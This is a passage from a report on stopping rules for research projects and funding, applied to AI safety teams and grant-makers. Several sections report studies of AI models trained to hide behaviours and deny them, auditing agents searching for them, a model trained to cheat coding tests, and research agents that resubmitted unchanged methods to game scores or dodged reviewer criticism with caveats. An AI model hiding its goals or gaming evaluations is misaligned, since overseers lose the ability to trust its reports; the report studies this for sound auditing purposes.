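Ederer and Manso then added a threat to the most successful arrangement, which was that the game would end after ten rounds for anyone whose profits were below a certain amount. Among the players who survived this cut, 45 percent finished at the school. The figure was 65 percent when those who failed the cut received a severance payment. Severance made players more willing to try other locations early on, but among all players, including those who failed the cut, its effect on finding the school was small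 enough to be due to chance. HHMI's two-year phase-out offers protection similar to severance.

The designers had made sure that exploring would be profitable. If the business district had been the best location, the group with nothing to lose for ten rounds would probably have wasted many of them. The players could also pass the cut by following the previous manager's advice, and Ederer and Manso say the harm from the threat depends crucially on this. A rule that ended the game for anyone who had not tried two other locations by round ten would have encouraged exploration. A kill criterion for a research team should therefore test what the team has learned about the new approach, because people will do ordinary, safe work if that is enough to satisfy the criterion.

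### Twenty projects

These findings show that stopping projects can lead to losses, but a funder also needs to know how the losses compare with the gains. Suppose a funder has 20 projects, of which 4 would succeed. A review stops 70 percent of the 16 that would fail and 20 percent of the 4 that would succeed. On average, that frees 12 places and loses 0.8 successes.

The 12 stopped projects would have produced 0.8 successes, a rate of 6.7 percent. If each freed place supports a full new project, stopping is worthwhile when new projects succeed more often than that. If the old projects were half finished and each place supports only half a new one, there is room for only 6 new projects, which must succeed more than 13.3 percent of the time.

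Switching has a cost too. If a freed place is worth a share f of a new project, and switching uses up a share c, the required success rate is 0.8/(12(f − c)). With a switching cost of a quarter of a project, the results are:

| What a freed place is worth | Required success rate without switching cost | Required success rate with switching cost |
|---|---|---|
| A full new project | 6.7% | 8.9% |
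| Half a new project | 13.3% | 26.7% |

If new projects are as good as the original 20, they succeed 20 percent of the time. Stopping is then worthwhile in every case except the last, where the move uses up half of each place's value. HHMI's two-year phase-out takes up two-sevenths of the next seven-year term. That would raise the success rate required of new projects from 6.7 to only 9.3 percent, and the departing scientist may well produce something useful in those two years.

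The arithmetic so far counts all successes equally. But the best ideas may look the worst early on, and then the review will tend to stop the most valuable projects. If the successes it stops are worth three times as much as an ordinary one, the 0.8 lost successes count as 2.4. To make up for that loss, new projects would have to succeed 20 percent of the time even if each freed place funded a full project, and stopping would no longer have any advantage.

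The review may also change what people propose, as Manso predicts. With no review, the funder gets 4 successes. With a review that doesn't affect proposals, it keeps 3.2 of those and gains 2.4 from 12 full new projects, for a total of 5.6. If researchers respond to the review by choosing safer work, and only 3 projects in 20 lead to anything important, the total falls to about 4.3, barely more than with no review. If the funder can also start only half as many new projects in the freed places, the total falls to 3.3, which is less than with no review. The effect on proposals can therefore matter more than the review's mistakes, and a funder won't see it by checking whether each decision to stop was correct.

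### The scientist who ignored the reviewers

People who argue for patience often tell stories like Mario Capecchi's, which opens a paper by Azoulay and colleagues. In 1980 Capecchi, at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. The third was to change chosen genes in mammalian cells by adding DNA that would find its matching sequence in the cell's own DNA. The reviewers thought the chance of the added DNA finding its match was vanishingly small. The NIH gave him the grant but strongly advised him to drop the third project.

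Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway. He later wrote that the NIH would have ended his funding if he had not produced strong evidence in time. He had it within four years, and the reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the techniques, which scientists have used to learn what thousands of genes do.

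Although the reviewers advised against the project, Capecchi could still fund it from the grant. He also worked to a deadline and met it. His story is therefore a better argument for letting scientists choose their work than for leaving them alone indefinitely.

It can't show how often such gambles succeed. Suppose 100 scientists ignore similar advice and 3 of them are right. Those 3 may lecture about it, while most of the other 97 lose their grants and have no reason to tell anyone. Someone who hears only the 3 stories can't tell whether the odds were 3 in 100 or 3 in 5. Nor would they hear from scientists who took the advice and dropped a good idea, who may never learn that it was good. To estimate the odds, someone would have to list every project that NIH reviewers advised against in a given year and find out what became of each idea, including those that other laboratories took up later.

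### Patience with people and with projects

Researchers with secure jobs can admit that an idea has failed and stop working on it, so this evidence conflicts less with the case for stopping than it seems to. In Manso's model, the worker's job has to be safe, but the worker abandons the new method after a single failure. HHMI investigators can likewise drop a failing approach at any time without losing their salaries. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also cut back its work on sparse autoencoders and moved to other subjects without putting its members' jobs at risk.

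A funder can't always separate the two. A company with one technology, or a scientist whose skills suit only one method, may have nothing else to work on if the project ends. The decision then depends largely on how good the test is and what else the money could buy. If the review in the example stopped half of the good projects instead of a fifth, new projects would need to succeed about 15 percent of the time instead of 6.7 percent, even if each place funded a full project. With a switching cost of a quarter of a project, they would need to succeed about 20 percent of the time, so stopping would gain nothing.

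Patience therefore makes most sense for open-ended exploration, where early results are not very informative and nobody has another promising way to reach the same goal. Stopping makes more sense when a clear test exists and good alternatives are available. The Foghorn team could compare its estimated costs with a target price, and X had other projects for its staff. Even a clear test can be inconclusive, as the dispute over aducanumab showed, but it still gives people results to debate.

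## How an AI safety team could use these devices

An AI safety team that trains a model to refuse harmful requests can measure its success within days, but a team trying to prove that a future system would stay honest, even when nobody can check its answers, may have nothing to test for years. One stopping rule won't suit both, so each team first has to decide what kind of event should end its project.

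### What could end a project

A kill criterion is usually a test that the method might fail, like Foghorn's price target. Such a test suits empirical work, where a team can run it with reasonable resources and repeat it if something goes wrong.

A project can also lose its purpose while its method is still working. Dalrymple cancelled ARIA's £18 million call because he no longer believed that AI companies would be slow to develop the same abilities. A team can write down an assumption like that at the start, along with what would show it to be false. Suppose a group is building a monitor that looks for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The group assumes that leading models will keep reasoning in readable text, so it could agree to stop if two of the three largest developers release models that don't.

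Or another method may do the same job with fewer resources, as the linear probe did for Google DeepMind's team. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting them. An AI agent then investigated each model, either by chatting alone or with one of 12 tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts by chatting alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts. No tool that read or altered the models' internal activations did as well. In one model, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 15 with each of two tools that didn't use activations. A team that compared sparse autoencoders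 only with chatting could easily have called them a success.

If a kill criterion depends on an alternative method that uses fewer resources, it should set limits on both the resources that method uses and the quality of its results. Otherwise, the team can nearly always justify continuing by naming some advantage the alternative lacks. For example, the team could agree to stop if another method finds at least 95 percent as many hidden behaviours with a tenth of the computing power. Someone outside the team should build the alternative, since the team has little reason to work hard on a method that would end its own project.

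Theorists will usually find kill criteria based on assumptions more useful than ones based on tests. Suppose three mathematicians want to prove that a certain way of training an AI keeps it honest. They can agree to stop if developers abandon that kind of training, or if someone finds a counterexample to a step the proof needs. They can also set a date for stating their main conjecture precisely enough for an outsider to try to refute it. Missing the date would not show that the idea is wrong, so it should lead to a review by other theorists instead of automatic closure. Cheaper rival approaches matter less in theoretical work, because no number of successful experiments can replace a proof.

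### A criterion for an invented project

Suppose five researchers want to build a tool that reads a model's activations and helps an auditing agent find hidden objectives, meaning goals that a model pursues but won't admit. Before starting in January 2027, they write:

> We will stop on 30 September 2027 unless an agent using our tool finds the hidden objective in at least 37 of 60 test models. Another team, which is not developing auditing tools, will train the models, each with a different objective, and keep them from us until the test. Our baseline is the same agent using the best tool that needs only ordinary access to a model. We expect it to find about half of the objectives. The other team will check this on separate models by 31 March and raise our pass mark if the baseline does better than that. That team's leader will run our test once, judge the answers, and report the result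 to the research director. If we stop, two of us will join the people improving the baseline tool, two will study models that deliberately underperform in tests, and one will spend six weeks publishing our results before joining them. The director has agreed to these moves and will pay all five of us until at least the end of the year.

The test scores the agent's final answer because a tool can produce useful evidence that the agent doesn't use. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one model to cheat on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Sparse autoencoders picked out features related to programming contests, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

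The researchers also need other models to practise on. Sheshadri and colleagues used only 12 of their 56 models while adjusting their tools. If the invented team adjusted its tool on the 60 test models, the tool might work only on those models' objectives.

### How many test models are enough?

Suppose the test had only 20 models and a pass mark of 14. A tool that finds 70 percent of hidden objectives would score 14 on average but fail 39 percent of the time by chance. A tool that finds 50 percent, no better than the expected baseline, would pass 6 percent of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 13 would cut the better tool's chance of failing to 23 percent but raise the weaker tool's chance of passing to 13 percent, so reducing both errors would require a larger test.

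| Test | Pass mark | Tool that finds 70% fails | Tool that finds 50% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 models, each with its own objective | 14 | 39% | 6% |
| 60 models, each with its own objective | 37 | 6% | 5% |
| 60 models, 15 objectives in four versions each | 37 | 28% | 15% |

The last row assumes that the tool either finds an objective in all four versions or misses it in all four, so the test has only 15 independent results. In practice the versions would agree only some of the time, and the error rates would fall somewhere between the last two rows. Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models also cover 14 behaviours in four versions each, so they provide less evidence than 56 unrelated models would.

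The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline tool found 58 percent of the objectives, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, a new tool that was no better would score 37 or more about a third of the time. Raising the pass mark to 42 would reduce that to about 4 percent, but then a tool that finds 70 percent would fail about 44 percent of the time. The team would need about 170 models to bring both error rates back to 5 or 6 percent. Discovering this in March is much better than discovering it in September, because the team can still ask for more models or decide that a 12-point improvement isn't worth the effort of measuring it.

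The models should also differ in how they acquired their objectives. Sheshadri and colleagues grouped models by how they were trained and found that the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest group to 22.2 percent on the hardest. Tools that used activations helped the agent on the easiest group but made it slightly worse on models that were trained more effectively not to confess. A team that tested only the easiest group might continue with a tool that fails on the models that matter most.

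But including several groups makes it tempting to continue the project because it did well on one of them. If the 60 models form four groups of 15, a tool that finds only half of the objectives on average has a 15 percent chance of finding at least 10 in any given group, and a 48 percent chance of doing so in at least one of the four. The decision should therefore depend on the total, although a good result in one group could be a reason to propose a new project with its own test.

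Even a clear pass would justify only more research. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that develops unintentionally.

### What makes a team obey its own rule?

A kill criterion is only a promise, and either the team or the people who control its budget can break it. Experiments on whether people keep to stopping rules they set for themselves have had conflicting results.

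In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the problem within four years and promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both of its leaders left.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. Its computing power came from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the second schedule, OpenAI could have dissolved the team before most of the computing power was due without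 ever falling behind.

The four-year deadline gave the team a goal but did not protect its resources. OpenAI's announcement did not set an earlier milestone, as DARPA might, that the team could meet to earn its next year of computing power. The invented team should therefore ask the director to reserve a fixed amount until the test, such as 2,000 hours a month on a particular type of chip. If the director cuts that amount, a failed test in September will be little evidence about the tool. The criterion should then lapse, and a director who still wants to end the project should have to give another reason.

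An organisation can also rewrite its own stopping rule, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The rule concerned building AI models, not choosing research, but it had the form of a kill criterion. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops that commitment and keeps narrower ones. For example, if Anthropic has a significant lead over competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay a highly capable model, but only while it believes it has that lead.

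Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. The company had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for more capable models. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

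Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, describes another problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving his own views. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He also points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and thinks the policy works best when it sets ambitious but achievable targets. Resistance to jailbreaks was one such target, and he believes the policy led Anthropic to build defences it would not otherwise have built.

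Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. Karnofsky may be right that the old rule was badly designed, but the critics also have a point, because others have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can drop when it becomes burdensome.

Anthropic's argument about competitors doesn't apply to a safety team choosing its research, because dropping a weak auditing tool doesn't give a less careful company an advantage. The problem of unclear thresholds does apply, and so does the pressure Karnofsky describes. If five people would lose their jobs over a score of 36 instead of 37, they would have a strong reason to argue that one of the test models was faulty. The invented team reduces this pressure by arranging its members' next projects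 in advance. It could also let the judge replace faulty models before seeing any scores, but not afterwards.

### When AI systems do the research

In 2026 two groups tested how well AI agents could do research on their own. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, but they gave it very different tasks.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents fix ten known faults in small language models, such as agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. Five agents at a time worked on a fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent could propose a training method, try it for about half an hour and see its score on several benchmarks. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, each with up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after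 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. But the cost difference would matter even if the agents were only as good as the researchers. Running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, excluding the computers that train the models. That is less than the cost of one researcher for a day. The team in this report's opening example spent a summer arguing about whether its baseline comparison was fair. Agents could probably have tested most of the objections in a week, although the team would still have had to make a decision and find its members other work.

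In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model access and additional computing power to write its own paper. The agents handled the engineering without help, except for one software bug. The original papers' authors graded one agent-written paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

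The agents gave up some work too readily and never stopped other work. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after small tests. One rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and did not try a fundamentally different one in the remaining 100-plus hours. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Nobody knows whether the abandoned ideas would have worked, though the human authors said those ideas resembled their own early approaches.

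This is early evidence from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents had to produce a paper, so they could not simply report failure. But an agent using another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems on one question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

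The two studies suggest that agents can speed up research when a computer can score each attempt, but help much less when someone has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. Even work that a computer can score may slow down as the problems get harder. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only when a model works on a task for days, so studying those faults would allow far fewer attempts than half-hour training runs do.

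A team should therefore set its review interval by how quickly it can get a result it trusts, not by how quickly its agents work. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval for comprehensive assessments of its models from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because frequent evaluations left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Waiting also has a drawback, since more powerful models were available by the time some of Anthropic's biological studies finished. A safety team could have one person spend a day rerunning the quick baseline whenever a leading model comes out, and run full tests twice a year.

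Theory teams have a good reason not to shorten their reviews at all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose agents write 40 proofs a month and a team can carefully check five. If the team reviewed all 40 every month, it would judge the other 35 largely on how convincing they look, so it would learn more by asking for fewer proofs.

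Agents also make it easier to pass a test by luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. Agents that don't cheat can also pass by luck if they try many ideas, which is why the invented team gets only one attempt.

### A protocol for one project

A team could write its answers to these steps on one or two pages before starting.

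1. Name the event that would end the project, whether a failed test, a false assumption or a cheaper method. If no test will exist for years, use an assumption, because a deadline for visible results would push theorists towards safe problems.
2. Ask someone outside the team to set the threshold and calculate how often the test would give the wrong answer. People tend to write poor rules for themselves, and a small test can easily end a good project.
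3. Have the director reserve money and computing power until the decision date, in amounts that anyone can check. Otherwise a budget cut could end the project before the test does.
4. Agree where each person will go if the project stops. People who would lose their jobs have a reason to dispute the result, and may avoid risky ideas from the start.
5. Keep the final test hidden from the team and its agents, and run it once. With enough attempts, even a useless method will pass.
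6. Check the assumptions and the cheapest rival whenever a leading model comes out, but keep full reviews far enough apart to do them properly. This meets the complaint that reviews take time away from research.
7. Let the team make the rule stricter, but require an outsider's approval and a written reason to loosen it. Circumstances do change, as Anthropic argued, and its critics' concern was that a company could release itself from its own promise.
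8. Write down what later result would reopen the project, and publish the data when it closes. Some stops will be mistakes, and another team may be the first to find out.

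## How a funder of AI safety research could use them

In the invented project, the research director promised to pay five people until the end of the year, even if their tool failed its test in September. A team funded by grants can make that promise only if its funder lets it keep spending after the project stops. How much of the protocol a team can follow therefore depends on the terms of its grant.

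### What current grants require

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems for the government, leads a fund called the Alignment Project. Its first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The fund's 16 backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, ARIA and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI's answers to applicants, recommends 4 to 6 months for projects AISI funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the fund as a whole. Teams can ask for more money, but AISI does not guarantee it.

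The standard agreement for these grants comes from DSIT, the government department that AISI belongs to, though other backers can set their own terms. Under the DSIT agreement, a team reports every month against milestones written for its project, and DSIT pays after the work is done. DSIT also reviews the grant every month and can then raise or cut the amount, change the measures of success, ask for a plan to improve, or end the grant. Either side can end it at any time with 30 working days' notice, and DSIT will not pay the cost of dismissing staff. AISI pays in the same way for its smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to AISI's *Grants*.

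Formally, DSIT can stop a project at least as easily as a DARPA program manager can. But monthly milestones mainly show whether a team did what it promised, which it can keep doing long after the work has stopped being useful. For example, Evidence Action installed its chlorine dispensers as planned, but far fewer people used them than GiveWell had expected.

The agreement also makes it awkward for a team to act on a decisive finding. The team can't change the funded work without DSIT's signature, though DSIT can change it by giving notice. Suppose a team learns in its second month that a simple baseline beats its method. It can deliver the remaining milestones and receive its money, or report the result and hope that DSIT agrees to a new plan. If DSIT considers the team's progress unsatisfactory, the agreement treats this as a default, and DSIT can demand back money it has already paid.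 AISI tells applicants that a team unable to finish may have to refund part of its grant unless it has valid reasons. A funder could remove most of this worry by adding one sentence saying that a clear negative result counts as satisfactory progress.

Coefficient Giving offered looser arrangements when it was called Open Philanthropy. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Projects would typically last six months to two years. Existing research organisations could apply for general support, which isn't tied to one project. The call lists no standard milestones. A team with general support can drop a failing method without asking anyone, but its funder has fewer chances to notice if the team keeps using it.

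### Stages, renewals, reserves and exits

With staged funding, the funder promises a total and releases it in parts, as DARPA does. A three-year grant of $3 million might begin with $1 million, with the rest to follow if an outside group confirmed at month 12 that the team's tool beat an agreed baseline. Each stage should test whether the next part of the work deserves money, whereas DSIT's monthly payments reimburse work that a team has finished.

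A funder can instead promise funding for only the first term and require the team to make a new case for another. The team then competes with new proposals even if it has passed every test. This is a better way to catch projects that work but are no longer needed, which was the problem with ARIA's cancelled call.

A team has to apply for renewal well before its grant ends. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer a short expression of interest within two weeks and to decide about two months after receiving a full proposal. With time to write the proposal, the process would take about three months, so a team with a 12-month grant would have to apply by month nine to get an answer before its money ran out. If its staff needed another three months to find other jobs, it would have to apply by month six, and the funder would be judging only half a year of work.

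A funder that requires teams to make a new case for further funding should also commit to a date when it will consider those cases, so that teams know there will be something to apply for. In February 2026 the British government announced, in a press release titled *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that the Alignment Project's second round would open that summer. By August, AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A team that began a six-month project in February would have been finishing at about that time.

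A reserve is money that a funder leaves uncommitted so that it can respond to new findings. If a funder with $30 million has promised all of it for three years, it can do little about a result that appears in month four. Keeping back $3 million would mean making one fewer three-year grant of $1 million a year at the start. The staff need to be free to leave the reserve unspent, or they will probably use it at the end of the year on whatever proposal is available. Under DSIT's terms, a team can't build up a reserve of its own, because it needs written consent to keep money left over at the end of the financial year.

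An exit grant pays a team for a while after the funder has decided to stop funding it. The grant covers salaries while people look for other work and gives them time to publish their data and hand over their software. HHMI's two-year phase-out is a generous example.

The last option is to give a program manager a fixed term and a fund that closes on a set date. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit that also backs the Alignment Project, organises much of its giving in time-bound funds led by specialists. Such a fund suits a donor who wants to support a field for a few years but has no staff who know it. The donor can leave when the fund closes without cancelling anything. However, a closing date three years away doesn't make a manager end a weak project in the first year, so the fund still needs stages or reviews. It would also share some of the problems of DARPA's programs, such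 as losing a manager's knowledge when they leave.

### What a review after one year would save

Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million a year for three years, committing $30 million. After one year it reviews them all and ends three, each with $2 million left to spend. It gives each team that loses its grant an exit grant of $0.5 million, enough for six months at the old rate. The funder saves $6 million and spends $1.5 million on exit grants, which frees $4.5 million, or 15 percent of the budget. That would pay for one and a half new three-year grants.

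The benefit is smaller than $4.5 million, because the three projects would have produced something with their $6 million. If each of the ten teams spends two weeks preparing for the review, that also uses about $0.4 million of paid work. And all ten teams, including the seven that continue, spend their first year unsure whether their funding will continue after it.

Insecurity could reduce the output from the $24 million that the funder still spends on the original ten projects. The last column of the next table shows how large that loss would have to be to cancel the gain. The table assumes that exit grants produce no research and that a dollar spent on a new project is worth as much as a dollar spent on the other work.

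| Value of the stopped work, per dollar, compared with new work | Gain after the cost of the review | Loss of output that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.1m | 17% |
| A quarter | $2.6m | 11% |
| Half | $1.1m | 5% |
| Three-quarters | −$0.4m | Already a loss |

If everyone on the ten teams spent a month's worth of time in the first year looking for another job, that alone would cost about $0.8 million, or 3.5 percent of the $24 million. The funder could accept this if the stopped projects were nearly worthless, but the gain would almost disappear if they were half as good as new ones. Monthly reports would be harder to justify. If each took the whole team one working day, they would cost about $1.2 million over the three years, three times as much as the single review.

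So the 15 percent justifies a review only if the funder can recognise projects that are much worse than what it would fund instead. A funder that chose three projects at random would lose nearly $2 million. The funder could reduce the cost by asking all ten teams for two pages on whether they would start the same project today, and fully reviewing only those whose answers raise doubts.

Exit grants take a quarter of the money saved here, but they let the funder tell all ten teams on their first day that they have money for at least 18 months. If the funder gave only six weeks' notice instead, roughly what DSIT's agreement gives, it would free about $5.7 million rather than $4.5 million. The difference of $1.2 million is 4 percent of the budget. All ten teams can plan around an exit grant, though only three ever receive one.

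Ending the project but keeping the team may be better still. If the three teams moved to new subjects, the funder would pay no exit grants and could redirect the full $6 million. But a team that needed six months to become useful in its new subject would use up $0.5 million, as much as its exit grant would have cost. A funder should therefore offer a new subject to teams whose skills carry over, such as a team that builds auditing tools and could improve a rival tool. A team that knows only one method may be better off with an exit grant.

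### Hiring on short money

Small organisations have trouble hiring on one-year funding, because good candidates can usually find a longer contract elsewhere. Applicants to the Alignment Project also raised a hiring problem in 2025, pointing out that AISI wanted projects to begin within about two weeks of signing an agreement, which left no time to recruit. AISI replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timetable and that it would not reject a strong proposal for this reason alone. But if a team spends three months hiring for a six-month project, half the project is over when the new person arrives.

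Short grants therefore favour groups that already have the right staff. AISI also does not cover training costs, and expects teams to have the skills they need. That is sensible for a project that has to deliver within months, but it does little to bring people into a new subject when a finding makes that subject promising.

Staged funding with an exit grant mostly answers this objection. A small organisation in the worked example could offer a researcher an 18-month contract and extend it for another 18 months if the project passed its review. Requiring a new case for funding every year would make the problem worse. A second funder would give the organisation some protection, but a DSIT recipient has to ask DSIT before accepting another funder's contribution to the same project, and DSIT can refuse.

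### Telling the funder bad news

A team that must report every month to someone who can end its grant has a good reason to describe its results favorably, and more frequent reports may only make it better at doing so.

AISI already separates advice from judgement when it chooses projects. It assigns each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who helps improve the proposal. A separate panel then assesses the proposal, because the sponsor might have become an advocate for it. A funder could also keep the two roles separate after the award. The sponsor would talk to the team each month and help interpret disappointing results, and other people would run the review after a year.

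The arrangement depends on what the sponsor may tell the reviewers. If the sponsor tells them everything, the team has no more reason to be frank than before, but reviewers who hear nothing may continue a project that the sponsor knows has failed. A reasonable compromise is for the reviewers to see the result of an agreed test, which the team can't hide, and to hear from the sponsor only if the team asks. The reviewers would still miss some bad news that the sponsor knows.

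The funder can also reward teams that propose ending their own projects. Suppose such a team receives nine months of exit money instead of six. At $1 million a year, the extra three months cost $250,000. If the offer leads the team to propose stopping three months before the review would have stopped it, the funder saves the same amount in project costs. A few teams might give up a good project to take the money, but they would be exchanging two years of funding for nine months, so most would do so only if they had somewhere better to go.

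### Who can judge the work?

The $40 million that Open Philanthropy expected to spend through its 2025 call would pay for about 40 grants if they averaged $1 million. If two outside experts spent two days reviewing each grant, the reviews would take 160 days of expert time, or most of one person's working year. The funder could easily afford that, but the people best able to judge the work are mostly doing research themselves. The field is also so small that many of them compete or collaborate with the team under review.

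Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its call that the 21 research areas leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew, and were not a list of the most important ones. It also set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Reviewers of such work have very little to measure after a year. If funders began ending grants based on annual reviews, researchers would have another reason to avoid these subjects.

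Outside tests can replace some of this judgement. A funder supporting five teams that build auditing tools could pay a sixth group to train one set of hidden test models for all of them. The funder would then not need five separate panels of experts. Offering managers a fixed term can also help, if researchers with the right knowledge would take the job for three years but not for a whole career.

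Kill criteria and time-limited programs are of little help with theoretical research. A funder can ask a theorist whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold, and other theorists can look for errors, but they may disagree about whether the line of work is promising, and neither tool resolves that disagreement. A funder would probably do better to give theorists longer grants and general support than to hold reviews that nobody is qualified to carry out.

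### When several funders leave at once

Coefficient Giving says that more than 20 other philanthropists want to hear about grants it recommends in AI safety and other fields. This helps a good team find money quickly, but it also means that many donors may hear from the same few people about which work has gone out of favour.

Suppose five funders each support two of the ten teams working on a method, and each funder has a 20 percent chance of wrongly deciding to leave. All five leave only once in 3,125 cases if they decide independently, but one time in five if they all follow the same adviser. An average of two teams lose their funding in either case. With a shared adviser, though, either all ten teams keep their funding or all ten lose it, and if all ten lose it, nobody is left working on the method who could discover the mistake.

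AISI's *How to apply* allows each funder in the Alignment Project to score applications by its own criteria, which offers some protection at the application stage. Funders could keep that independence when they review grants by each writing down their decision before discussing it with the others. They could also hold their reviews at different times of year, so that a team that loses one funder has a chance to approach another, which could act within weeks if it had a reserve.

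A funder can also explain a change of direction precisely enough that others don't overreact. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for ways of finding the features inside AI models, with a focus on "diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders", which it described as the most widely studied approach. Another donor could read that as a reason to support alternatives, but it doesn't imply that autoencoders are useless.

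These measures make a joint exit less likely, but all the funders could still read the same disappointing paper and honestly reach the same conclusion. To guard against that, the five could agree in advance to keep one of the ten teams going for two more years, each paying $200,000 a year. They would have to sign the agreement while the method was still popular, because few donors will volunteer to pay for work they have just decided to leave.
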